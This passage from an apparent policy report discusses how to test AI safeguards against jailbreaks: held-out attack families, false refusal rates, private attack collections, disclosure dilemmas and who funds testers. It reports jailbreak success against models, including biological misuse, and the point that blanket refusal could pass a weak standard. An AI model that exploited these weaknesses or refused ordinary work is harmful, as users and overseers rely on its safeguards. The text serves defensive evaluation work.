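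Researchers haven't agreed on where one attack family ends and another begins, and the surveys' taxonomies conflict. To compare safeguards, though, a standard needs a shared set of families more than it needs the correct one. FAR.AI's 75% threshold for universal jailbreaks is also arbitrary, but it still lets people compare four models. A shared set doesn't justify statements such as "this safeguard resists 90% of attack families", because that percentage depends on how finely someone divided the attacks. MLCommons also wants to keep its taxonomy stable over time, which conflicts with its aim of revising it as new jailbreaks appear. After each revision, it would have to rescore old models to keep the comparisons valid.

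A good score may also make people overconfident. FAR.AI states that passing its test doesn't show that a model is secure. Yet according to the subheading of *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", although government testers had already found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. An Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that the findings reflected the company's sustained investment in safeguards. That may be true, but it shows how readily a developer will take credit for a pass.

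Careful wording would reduce this risk but not remove it. A tester could report "no weakness found in these eight families", give the number of attempts and the highest success rate consistent with the results, and decline to award a pass. Readers will still compare the numbers, and they will pay more attention to a zero in a table than to the note underneath. Any published ranking has this drawback, which has to be weighed against having only the developers' own accounts.

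Some of the money for held-out tests might do more good if spent on expert red-teaming or rapid repair. No named source seems to argue that either should replace held-out tests, but work on both makes the argument plausible. Davies reports that experts needed about 5 hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A few hours of expert work can therefore produce a working attack and show how much effort it takes. Peng and colleagues' Rapid Response helps against attacks from any family once someone notices them.

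Held-out tests are still worth running because they help with both expert red-teaming and rapid repair. A developer can run the same test on every new model and compare the results, whereas the results of expert red-teaming also depend on the testers' skill and luck. The test can also show whether a repair fixed more than the reported example. Rapid repair depends on people reporting what they find, and AI Frontiers describes inconsistent reporting channels, nondisclosure agreements that keep vulnerabilities secret, and researchers who fear that testing a model will break its developer's rules. A developer who relies on reports will therefore miss some attacks. But if a developer can run only one kind of test on a dangerous model, it should be expert red-teaming, because a held-out test can't show what a determined attacker would achieve.

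Finally, a collection of unpublished jailbreaks could help criminals if it leaked. For a similar reason, FAR.AI removes details from its public report and gives the full version only to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers who request it. A standard would need similar limits on access, and a leak would be worse if one organization held the attacks for every developer.

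Secrecy creates another problem, which no source seems to raise. Suppose a tester finds that a held-out attack gets help with biological weapons from a model that millions of people use. If the tester tells the developer, the attack can't serve as a held-out test again, but keeping it secret leaves the weakness open. The tester should tell the developer at once. Every successful attack therefore has to leave the collection after one use, so the collection loses its most informative attacks fastest.

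### What a workable standard would require

A standard for safeguard classifiers and probes could require developers to retrain without each attack family in turn and publish the attack success rates at a fixed false refusal rate. An outside body would define the families, and FAR.AI's list could supply a first version of them. For example, a developer could remove all 17 transformations from a classifier's training data and measure how many transformed requests it misses. Sangfor already retrains its small classifier within a day, so retraining for five families would take it less than a week.

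Refusal training is harder to test with held-out families, because repeating a large model's safety training for each family could cost a great deal. A developer could use a smaller model trained the same way, but the result might not carry over to the large one. It is more realistic for a third party to run a private set of attacks on the finished product. This would also test all the layers of protection together, which retraining one classifier can't do.

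That private set needs a regular supply of new attacks. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, runs public jailbreak contests with a community of more than 23,000 people and uses them to spot emerging techniques. The tester could use only attacks that appeared after the developer stopped collecting training data. If the recombination hypothesis of *Adversarial Déjà Vu* is right, this would mostly measure resistance to new combinations of old skills. The result would still be useful if the tester reported it that way.

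The tester also has to know what the developer trained on. Developers needn't publish their training prompts, because a dated list of the attack families and techniques they used would be enough for most comparisons. Attackers could learn from a public list which techniques the safeguard had not been trained on, though no named source appears to have raised this objection. To avoid this, the developer could give the list to the tester in confidence, and the tester could publish only whether each family was held out.

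Published results should include the safeguard's score on the attack family it handled worst, as well as its average across families. They should also include the false refusal rate. FAR.AI's criterion leaves this rate out, so a model that refused every request would meet the Minimal Standard. FORTRESS already reports separate scores for a model's tendency to produce harmful content and its tendency to refuse harmless requests. Published results could also rate the severity of successful attacks, since a weakness that exposes dangerous capabilities needs fixing before one that exposes nothing new.

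Testers should also try each request more than once. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests. Trying each request only once would have missed at least some of that weakness.

### Who would pay

It makes sense for developers to pay for tests that involve retraining, since only they can run them. These tests cost little compared with developing a leading model, but the expense could matter to a small company that trains its own classifiers. A standard could exempt models below some level of dangerous capability.

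Paying for a third party is harder, because a tester who depends on developers' money has a reason to please them. Gray Swan evaluates models privately for AI companies and also publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched on December 1, 2026. It says it funds the public evaluations itself, controls what they report and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. These are sensible precautions, but the companies it ranks are still potential customers. Gray Swan also developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes its own AI models. The partnership evidently didn't secure NVIDIA a good result everywhere, since one of its open models did worst on prompt injection, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time.

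FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it too tests models for developers before release. AI Frontiers, co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, warns that developers have an incentive to downplay the severity of what outsiders find. A contract for held-out testing should therefore let the tester publish the scores without the developer's approval, after a short delay to fix whatever the test uncovers.

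Governments could pay for the testing directly, as the UK does through AISI. They could also choose the tester themselves and charge every developer above a certain size a fee, so that the companies that create the risk pay for the testing. No source found for this report proposes such a fee for held-out tests. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its Minimal Standard for models they buy. A government could ask for held-out results in the same way, and developers who wanted the contract would have to pay for the tests.

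Open models would take less work to test because the tester can run them on its own computers, so the developer never sees the prompts and the same attacks can be reused on several models. But reporting a weakness to the developer does less good, because copies that people have already downloaded will keep it.
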